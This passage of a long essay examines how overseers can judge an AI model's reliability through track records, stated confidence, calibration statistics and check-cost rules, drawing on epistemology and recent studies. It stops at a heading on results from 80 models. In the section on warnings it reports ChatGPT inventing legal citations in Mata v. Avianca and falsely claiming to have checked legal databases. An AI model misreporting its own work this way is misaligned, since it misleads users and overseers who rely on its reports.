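A language model may be closer to the parrot than to the expert. If so, Brandom wouldn't credit it with knowledge, but an overseer could still infer the facts from its reports, as people do from thermometer readings. Somebody must be able to give reasons for that inference, and the overseer can be that person.

### The mark of a good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig imagines people who have no concept of knowledge but depend on each other for information. An inquirer on the ground wants to know whether a tiger is coming, and Fred, who is up a tree, can see further. Fred is a good informant if he is likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purpose and if the inquirer can detect some property of his that correlates with being right, in this case his position in the tree. On Craig's view, the concept of knowledge grew out of the inquirer's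 need to pick out people like Fred.

The informant needs a detectable mark because an inquirer can't observe reliability directly. If she could see which people were right about the tiger, she wouldn't need to ask them. This definition doesn't require informants to detect the mark in themselves. The pottery expert's mark is her track record, which her colleagues can see but she can't.

A track record can therefore serve as the mark of a reliable source, at least for people who have access to it. Stated confidence is easier to get because it comes with each report, but a listener can't tell from "95% sure" alone whether the source is right more often when it says so. To use stated confidence as a mark, the listener needs evidence that the source is more accurate when it is more confident. This usually means that someone has graded a sample of its reports along with their confidence figures.

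With that evidence, stated confidence can help an inquirer decide which of a model's answers to accept, which an overall track record can't do. The two imaginary models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. An inquirer who needs a 95% chance of being right can't use any answer from the model that always gives 90%, but she can use the 800 that the other model marks 97.5%. An inquirer who needs only 85% can use all 1,000 of the first model's answers, 100 of which are wrong. She would accept the same 800 from the second model, 20 of which are wrong, and look elsewhere for the other 200 answers. If she needs only a 50% chance, she can accept every answer from either model, so the confidence figures don't affect her choice.

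Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a track record is too coarse a guide to reliability in the cases where people most need help. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a medical benchmark, but it might do so by using shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. They cite an experiment in which a small language model learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using actors' names, and swapping in a different name often reversed the classification. The doctor would struggle to check the model's record on similar patients instead, because which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is trying to find out.

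This problem is less serious for routine patients. A hospital can group them by age, symptoms and test results, which it knows before diagnosis, and work out the model's accuracy in each group. The doctor's patient is a hard case because few or no earlier patients share the features that matter.

Queloz and Beckmann think she should rely on evidence about the mechanism that produces the answer. In one study they describe, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. The researchers found that the symptoms triggered activity inside the model representing preeclampsia, and that this activity led to the answer. When they suppressed it, the model's first choice became decreased appetite,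 which fits a different diagnosis. So the model had reached its answer by first inferring the disease, as a doctor would.

Such a finding supports trust without any track record or stated confidence. But Queloz and Beckmann report that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task on different occasions, so a sound mechanism behind one diagnosis may not be the one behind the next. The doctor also can't inspect the model herself. She would need specialists to tell her that answers produced this way are usually right, and they would have to learn that partly by grading answers.

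Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings reveal its age. A person can also be a mere source of information, as when a guest's wet clothes show that it is raining. Craig holds that someone who lacks the relevant belief can only be a source of information, and so lacks knowledge. On this view, if language models have no beliefs, they are only sources of information, like the tree, even though they answer in sentences.

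Classing a model with the tree changes who has to look out for errors, though it doesn't make the model less accurate. An informant can work out why someone is asking and volunteer a warning. A tree may grow no ring in a year of severe drought, and the forester has to know this because the tree shows no sign of the missing ring. Language models don't clearly belong with either, because they can produce a relevant warning whether or not they believe anything.

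### Speakers who don't know what they are telling

Many philosophers have held that a listener can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) gives two well-known counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes. In the first, a creationist called Stella teaches biology to fourth-graders. She has read the textbooks but doesn't believe in evolution. She tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the children now know this, although Stella doesn't.

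In the second, an optometrist tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. Her belief is unjustified because she had good reason to distrust her eyes. Fred knows nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust Persia, so he can learn from her that there was a badger.

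Persia resembles the pottery expert, since both have working eyes, poor grounds for trusting them, and a listener better placed to judge their eyesight. Stella's case bears more directly on AI because she doesn't believe what she teaches. If Lackey is right about Stella, a model's lack of belief in its statements doesn't by itself stop people from learning from them. But Stella does have other relevant beliefs, since she knows what the textbook says and deliberately sticks to it. One could also say that the children learn from the textbook's authors, who do believe in evolution, and that Stella only passes the information along. A model trained on both good and bad sources may have no such expert behind a given answer.

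Lackey's own theory requires the speaker to be a reliable reporter and the listener to have enough reason to trust the speaker that doing so isn't irrational. She supports the second requirement with the example of a notebook dropped by aliens, which seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence against the report, but believing it would be irrational because there is nothing in its favour either.

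Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Reid hold that listeners may believe what people say unless there is a reason not to. Reid based this partly on humans' natural disposition to tell the truth. That disposition is no reason to believe a language model by default, so even his followers could ask for evidence that a model is reliable.

Others think that the speaker's personal assurance is what justifies the listener's belief. A model without intentions couldn't give one. But Lackey points out that an eavesdropper, whom the speaker assures of nothing, seems just as justified as the person addressed. If so, the lack of an assurance matters little to a model's user, provided there is other evidence that the model is reliable.

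In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker restates her 1987 argument that reliabilism can't fully explain how people learn from testimony. She argues that giving and receiving testimony are a single skill, because both require understanding what it is to tell someone something. That includes understanding that people should tell others only what they know. To follow this norm, a speaker has to distinguish what she knows from what she is guessing, which is close to knowing how reliable she is. On this view, a model that doesn't understand telling can't testify, however accurate it is, though its user could still treat its output as evidence, like an instrument reading.

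Fricker also considers what a listener needs if knowledge requires a reliable method, one that couldn't easily have led to error. People lie and make mistakes, so she can't simply believe everything. She needs a filter that would block *every* false statement she might easily meet. The filter can be conscious or automatic, and whether it works depends on her surroundings. For example, Ella, a teenager, can spot lies among her old friends, who rarely lie and blush when they do. When she moves to a school full of practised liars, she can no longer spot the lies, although her abilities haven't changed.

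By this standard, someone who believes all of the first imaginary model's answers gains no knowledge even from the 900 right ones, since she could easily have received a wrong one. Nor would she gain knowledge by accepting only the second model's 97.5% answers, because a few of those are wrong too. Fricker herself questions whether knowledge from testimony requires such strict reliability. Under Goldman's looser requirement for justified belief, the second model's confidence figures help a listener decide which answers to accept.

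### What a chatbot's user can check

Engineers often say that AI must be transparent and reliable before people will trust it. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, thinks that wouldn't be enough for an individual user. Companies keep many details of their models secret, and even a user who knew them all couldn't work out how likely a given answer is to be true. Magnus also doubts that any single reliability figure would mean much, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the models.

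He then considers how people usually judge what they read online. An expert style is a useful sign in human writing, because people who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but chatbots can produce the style without the accuracy. He thinks confident or hesitant wording doesn't help either, because a chatbot's settings determine it independently of the claim. Asking several chatbots adds little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

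A user can also test a chatbot on things she already knows, but the test can mislead her. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science that he has written about himself. When he asked directly, it said it had no information. If he first asked about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, it could give a good answer and then several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. A user who knew enough to check the first answer would have trusted the chatbot just when it became unreliable. Magnus observes that an ordinary source would only by coincidence stop being reliable exactly where the user's own knowledge ends.

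These examples come from 2023 chatbots, and some of Magnus's explanation is also out of date. He holds that a chatbot models only discourse, which is hard to reconcile with the preeclampsia experiment. His point about spot checks doesn't depend on that claim, but it applies mainly to individuals. An institution can have specialists grade answers on obscure topics, try several wordings of each question and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. Good test results could be such a reason, and the user would hold it, just as Brandom's colleagues hold the reason for trusting the expert.

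### Who has to give the warning

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask more of the AI system itself, setting three conditions for relying on it in high-stakes work. Users must be able to inspect and contest its output, it must not discount the knowledge of particular groups, and it must have "epistemic humility", which requires it to represent and communicate the limits of its competence. A system that falls short on one condition can't compensate by doing well on another.

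They argue for humility on the grounds that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise when a particular case is beyond its competence. Drawing on Sosa's idea of second-order competence, the skill a hunter uses to judge which shots are worth taking, they conclude that a trustworthy system must be able to identify and communicate the conditions that limit its reliability.

The starting point is correct, and the imaginary model that is "90% sure" of everything illustrates it. But its users lack a warning about the risky answers, and that warning could come from a source other than the model. Sosa's hunter has to judge her own chances because she is alone. If a guide told her which shots to take, she could hit just as often without that skill.

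Karnatak and colleagues discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. According to Magnus, it also claimed to have checked legal databases, which it could not do. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures of humility, first when ChatGPT produced the citations without a warning and again when it said the cases were real.

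Suppose the developer had fixed this in one of two ways. In the first, the model learns to recognise when it may be inventing a citation and adds "I can't confirm that this case exists." In the second, the model is unchanged, but a separate program looks up every citation in a legal database and adds a similar note when it finds nothing. If the notes appear beside the same citations, they protect the lawyers equally well. Only the first model knows anything about its own reliability, but the argument for humility gives no reason to prefer it.

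Karnatak and colleagues could accept much of this. They don't assume that AI systems have self-awareness, and they judge a system by whether its outputs function as if it had the relevant qualities. They also write that the system "must be able to recognise" when it is beyond its reliable scope, and they locate this ability primarily in the model. But they recommend basing warnings on signals such as the quality of the retrieved documents or agreement between sources, in preference to the model's stated confidence, which they say tends to be high whether or not the answer is right. Both signals can come from software outside the model. A pocket calculator that displays "E" when a result is too long for its screen also communicates a limit of its competence, using a simple test that an engineer built in.

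Their evidence fits this weaker reading. They cite MetaMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, some of which have no correct option. Models that do well on ordinary medical tests don't necessarily detect when the right answer is missing. This is good evidence that accurate models don't necessarily provide warnings, but it doesn't establish where the warnings should come from.

They also describe AVA-AI, a research assistant that answers from a fixed collection of reports and has had more than 2,200 professional users. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it wasn't very capable. After the developers expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing, so a refusal became a useful mark in Craig's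 sense.

A warning from outside the model is only as reliable as the check that produces it. Karnatak and colleagues describe a study in which three legal research tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of the cited sources were real but didn't support the claim. A program that only checked whether a case existed would pass those citations. Catching them would take a lawyer or a program that could read the decision. Warnings also need to continue throughout a conversation, because a user who asks "are you sure?" may get a reassuring reply that the database search didn't check.

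A model's own warning would be most valuable when someone asks a new kind of question and nobody has a database to search or a record of similar cases. Even then, the listener would need evidence that the model's warnings tend to come with its wrong answers.

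## What measured accuracy tells an overseer and what confidence in each report adds

An overseer can measure a model's accuracy by drawing 1,000 of its past reports at random and grading them. If 950 are right, the best estimate is 95%, but another 1,000 reports would give a slightly different figure. For a sample of n reports of which a share p̂ are right, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

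If a model is right in 950 out of 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so its accuracy on such cases is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%.

The margin of error is much wider for a small part of the record. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports are about tax and 45 of those are right. That is 90%, plus or minus about 8 points, so the overseer can't tell whether the model is worse at tax than at other things. Checking many topics for weak spots makes this harder. If a model were exactly 95% accurate in each of twenty topics, and the sample had 50 reports on each, about two topics would show 45 or fewer right by chance.

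Some failures are so harmful that the overseer hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent reports is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so seeing no failures in n reports rules out rates much above 3/n with 95% confidence. After 50 reports with no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 6%, and after 300 it could still be about 1%. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 reports, an overseer would have to grade about 30,000 and find no failures.

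These figures depend on the graders being right and the reports being independent. An overseer learns less from ten questions asked a hundred times each in slightly different words than from 1,000 different questions.

### Which cases the figure covers

Suppose a model answers a question about inheritance tax on a Portuguese farm. That answer belongs to the class of all the model's answers, the class of its answers on tax, the class of its answers on Portuguese law and the class of its answers given on a Wednesday. The model's accuracy may differ between these classes, and the overseer has to choose which class's accuracy to apply to this answer.

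Epistemologists call this the generality problem and usually raise it against reliabilists such as Goldman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* quotes Richard Feldman's 1985 version, in which the belief that it is sunny comes from a perceptual process, a visual process and a process that occurs on Wednesdays, among others. If the class is so narrow that it contains only this belief, its reliability is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. If the class is very wide, a careful look and a quick glimpse get the same reliability.

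According to the encyclopedia, no solution has won wide acceptance. In 2004 James Beebe proposed starting with processes that solve the same type of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind, then taking the broadest class that has no statistically relevant subdivisions. An overseer could try this by splitting the tax answers by country, length and so on until further splits show no difference in accuracy. But the groups would soon be too small to measure accuracy reliably, since 50 tax answers might include only one or two about Portugal.

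Zalabardo's reply to Brandom is easier to put into practice. Brandom's driver can't tell real barns from fakes, so his reliability depends on which region is chosen. Zalabardo answers that a fake barn matters to the extent that the driver is likely to end up in front of it, and that borders matter only because they affect where he is likely to be. An overseer can likewise weight the graded cases by how often each kind will come up. If a model is right for 96% of adults and 85% of children, a clinic where 80% of the patients are children should expect 87.2% accuracy, whatever average the developer published.

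This gives the clinic a suitable average, but it doesn't pick out the children whose diagnoses are most likely to be wrong. Stated confidence can help by giving the overseer another way to divide the cases. The two imaginary models described earlier each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. The flat model gives every answer 90% confidence, while the sorting model gives 800 answers 97.5% and the other 200 answers 60%. An overseer might never find those two groups by looking at topic or length. The overseer still has to grade a sample of each group to learn its accuracy, and with 200 answers marked 60%, the margin of error is about 7 points.

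### Evidence of reliability beyond the track record

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops an externalist theory for algorithms called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the algorithm's purpose. Durán contrasts this with transparency, the view that people are justified when they can trace how the algorithm's inner workings led to the output.

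For Durán, reliability is a propensity and "not merely a matter of track record". People can find evidence of it in what he calls reliability indicators, which come in three types:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, tests on unfamiliar data and the past success of the methods used.
- **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns whether experts have built established knowledge into the algorithm.
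- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, experiments and replications through which a community accepts or rejects the outputs.

People have similar reasons to trust a microscope. Its makers rely on the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can dispute their observations.

Durán bases his main argument that accuracy is not enough on a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Durán says it was right about 95% of the time, although the figure he cites, 0.954, is an AUROC and not a share of right answers. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues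 that this still gives nobody a reason to believe someone is a criminal based on their face. He says the categories have no connection to what researchers know about crime, and developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings.

The example is less decisive than Durán suggests. He also doubts that the network would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos. If he is right, Wu and Zhang measured accuracy over the wrong class of cases, and testing the network on more varied photos would have exposed this. His pneumonia example is stronger. Researchers found that a system for predicting pneumonia patients' risk rated those with asthma as low risk, and this was statistically accurate. But physicians assumed that the predictions were for patients who all received the same care, when the predictions actually reflected differences in care. A hospital that used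 the scores to decide who needed less care could have put asthmatic patients in danger. More accuracy tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this problem, but a doctor who knew about asthma could have noticed it.

The other indicators are most useful where graded cases are scarce. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgment. Durán calls such systems locally reliable. Someone who knew how Watson's developers had specified it might have expected trouble abroad before hospitals there had any results to grade.

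Durán admits that he doesn't explain how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. His theory therefore doesn't tell an overseer how far to trust an algorithm that has a 95% track record but that a respected oncologist has criticized in an article. He also leaves unclear who has to know about the indicators. By his definition, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the algorithm is reliable, but he also writes that justification comes from identifying the indicators, which somebody has to do. Either way, the algorithm doesn't have to know anything about its own reliability.

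### Guarantees on average and for each case

Statisticians have a method, conformal prediction, that turns a sample of past errors into a guarantee about new cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version using a doctor who wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure:

1. Split the past patients into two groups, and use one group to fit any rule that predicts the drop from a patient's features.
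2. Apply the rule to the other group and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With m patients in this group and a target of 95%, take the error in position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up, and call it q̂.
4. For a new patient with features x and predicted drop μ̂(x), report the interval

$$\hat{C}(x) = [\hat{\mu}(x) - \hat{q},\; \hat{\mu}(x) + \hat{q}]$$

With 99 patients in the second group, the doctor takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 mmHg and the predicted drop is 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This works no matter how bad the prediction rule is, because a bad rule produces wide intervals.

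The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that all orderings of the patients, including the new patient, are equally likely. If the clinic starts seeing a different kind of patient, the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they do well enough for everyone else. For example, if 5% of patients are under 25, and the intervals are wrong for all of them but right for everyone else, coverage is exactly 95%.

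The doctor would prefer a 95% guarantee for each patient. Statisticians had already proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about how features and outcomes are related. If features such as age vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must give almost every patient an interval of infinite average length. This is because no past patient had exactly the same features as the new one, and without assumptions the outcome could change abruptly at that point.

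Barber and colleagues therefore examine a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong interval, and even if all of them belong to the same 10% group, 95% of that group is covered. But such intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. A doctor can do better by naming a limited set of groups in advance, such as patients with similar features, or by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites later methods that relax the guarantee or add assumptions.

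It also cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome given a case's features. If the outcome is 1 for a right report and 0 for a wrong one, that average is the probability that the report is right. A model assessing itself faces the same limit if it has only past cases and the new case's features to go on. Requiring a trustworthy model to guarantee its reliability in each case without assumptions would therefore be too strict, because no outside tester could meet that standard either. Confidence figures can still be useful without such a guarantee.

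### When a report is worth checking

Let p be the probability that a report is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check. Assume that a check always finds an error in time to prevent the loss. Accepting the report unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and checking it costs c. The overseer should therefore check when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

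Suppose an error costs $20 and a check costs $3, so a report is worth checking if it has less than an 85% chance of being right. Each answer from the flat model has a 10% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 0.1 × $20 = $2, less than the $3 for a check. The overseer therefore accepts all 1,000 answers, and the 100 errors cost $2,000. Checking every answer would cost $3,000.

With the sorting model, an answer marked 97.5% has an expected loss of 0.5 and one marked 60% has an expected loss of 8. The overseer accepts the 800 answers marked 97.5% and checks the 200 marked 60%, which contain 80 of the 100 errors. The checks add 600 to the total loss and the 20 errors that get through add 400, for a total of 1,000. The confidence figures halve the total loss, although the two models are equally accurate.

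How much they save depends on the cost of a check:

| Cost of one check | Flat model | Sorting model | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Check all: 400 | Check all: 400 | 0 |
| 1 | Check all: 1,000 | Check 200: 600 | 400 |
| 3 | Accept all: 2,000 | Check 200: 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | Accept all: 2,000 | Check 200: 1,600 | 400 |
| 10 | Accept all: 2,000 | Accept all: 2,000 | 0 |

If checks are very cheap or very expensive, the overseer treats every answer the same way and the figures make no difference.

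The saving comes from discrimination, regardless of what supplies the marks. If a separate program sorted the flat model's answers into groups with the same accuracies, the overseer would save the same 1,000, even though the model would still have no information about which of its answers were risky.

Calibration matters when a wrong confidence figure leads to a wrong decision. Suppose the sorting model overstated its confidence and marked its two groups 100% and 90%. An overseer who took the marks literally would expect a loss of 2 per answer in the second group, accept everything and pay 2,000. An overseer who had graded a sample would read "90%" as 60% and pay 1,000, as before. If the marks were 100% and 80%, even an overseer who took them literally would still check the second group, because 80% is below the 85% threshold.

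Checks help less when they miss some errors. If a check catches only half of the errors, the overseer's best choice is still to check the 200 answers, but 40 of the 80 errors in them go uncaught and the total rises to 1,800.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested a confidence threshold on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the system accepted nearly every answer, 23.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. A stricter threshold brought this down to 9.4%, but the system then accepted answers to only 63.7% of the questions. These percentages imply that the stricter threshold held back about 105 answers, of which about half were wrong. With a loss of 20 per uncaught error and 3 per check, checking all of the roughly 296 answers would give a total loss of about 890, while checking only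 those 105 would give about 675, including the errors that get through. The saving is smaller than in the invented example because about 18 wrong answers had high confidence.

The rule leaves out some things an overseer has to consider. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, put AI models in the overseer's position in 324 scenarios where they had to decide whether to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner. Some tests were worthless because no result could have changed what the model should do next. Others were informative but cost too much, such as one that cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models persistently ran tests they didn't need. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios where skipping the test was best. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so an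 AI overseer can apply this kind of rule well.

A check can also be worth more than the rule implies, because the result may improve later decisions. An overseer who never checks answers marked 97.5% will never find out if they stop being right 97.5% of the time. Grading a few of them at random is therefore worthwhile, even though the rule is to accept each one.

Sometimes an overseer who doesn't rely on the AI's answer will use their own judgment instead of having the answer checked. *Beyond Accuracy* shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can then lead to better decisions than a more accurate one, if it is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person would get 80% of any set of these questions right. They should always accept the flat model's answers, which are right 90% of the time. Another model is right on 780 of the 800 answers it marks as safe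 but on only 100 of the 200 it marks as risky, so its accuracy is 88%. If the person accepts its safe answers and replaces the risky ones with their own, they get 780 + 160 = 940 of the 1,000 right, or 94%.

This advantage disappears if the person is only guessing, since they should then defer to the AI every time. The paper also reports an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, with advice from AIs of varying accuracy and discrimination. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

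### How people respond to confidence

The calculations above assume that people use the confidence figures. But in most chatbots, users see only the text of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities and not shown to participants.

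When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' hidden confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a further experiment, the models began their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the wording was more confident. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet the participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most of them had no expertise in the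 subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but couldn't improve on it without some way to check it.

Other researchers have found that expressions of doubt can prompt such checks. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one study in which uncertainty cues made users more likely to verify information themselves, and another in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. But more cautious users may also reject good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

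Confidence labels and percentages may have only a small effect on how accurate people think an answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw high confidence indicated, such as "85%", and others saw low confidence, such as "30%". On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell, and it fell most when the answer had been shown with high confidence.

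The experiment measured first impressions, since each person saw one answer. Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the confidence shown gave no information about which answers were right, and people lost nothing by largely ignoring it. The results don't show how people would treat a confidence figure that had proved useful to them before.

In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview. These differences can undermine the checking rule, because someone who thinks "85%" means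 "already verified" will skip a check they might have made if they had read it as a 15% chance of error.

Whether people adopt an AI's answer also depends on its explanation and on their confidence in their own answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence in their own answer at one out of five, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at five.

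With enough feedback, people can learn to correct misleading confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence alone whether it was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, people judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI. In effect, they had learned how accurate the AI was at each confidence level, as an overseer can from a graded sample. Learning was harder when the AI was more often right at low confidence than at high confidence. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the others.

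The task was easier than judging a real model. The AI's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, far better than anyone could do with the hidden confidence figures in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Real users also seldom learn right after each answer whether it was correct.

Without feedback on whether a model's answers were right, people may learn nothing from experience about how accurate it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult two-option questions with AI assistants that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half of the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the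 time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't, and so couldn't see either assistant's track record, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive.

An institution can avoid some of these problems by grading the reports itself and applying the checking rule in software. In Ortiz's experiment, the system automatically rejected every answer below the threshold, so nobody had to decide what a confidence of 0.8 meant.

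## How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

An overseer who wants to check only the riskiest reports needs a confidence figure for each one. The four main ways to get this figure from a language model can give very different results for the same answer.

### Ways of getting a confidence figure

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, tested this measure on multiple-choice questions, using the model's probability for the letter of each option. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones.

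Labelling each option with a letter gives it a single wording and a single token, so the model doesn't split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, as it does in free text. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely; it was better at comparing options than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

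Kadavath and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is called P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, perhaps because a model tends to make the mistakes it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its attempts at a question before asking about one of them improved its judgments, especially when the answers were short.

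The same researchers also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, their chance of answering correctly. Each model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Calibration was often poor on other kinds of task.

Another method is to prompt the model for both an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. But the numbers tend to cluster. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated confidences lie between 80% and 100% and are multiples of five. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that if a model gives nearly every answer the highest confidence, researchers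 shouldn't try to calibrate the scores, because they no longer rank the answers. A more detailed prompt may still get useful numbers from the same model.

Models can also express doubt in words such as "probably", which a second model can convert into a number. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models rank probability words much as people do but attach distorted probabilities to them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that each model's ranking of the words stayed fairly stable from task to task, but that the words didn't reliably mark different levels of the model's internal confidence.

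The last method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the new answers match the original. If eight of ten match, the confidence is 80%. Ten extra answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and for free text somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets a confidence of 100%.

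### Results from 80 models

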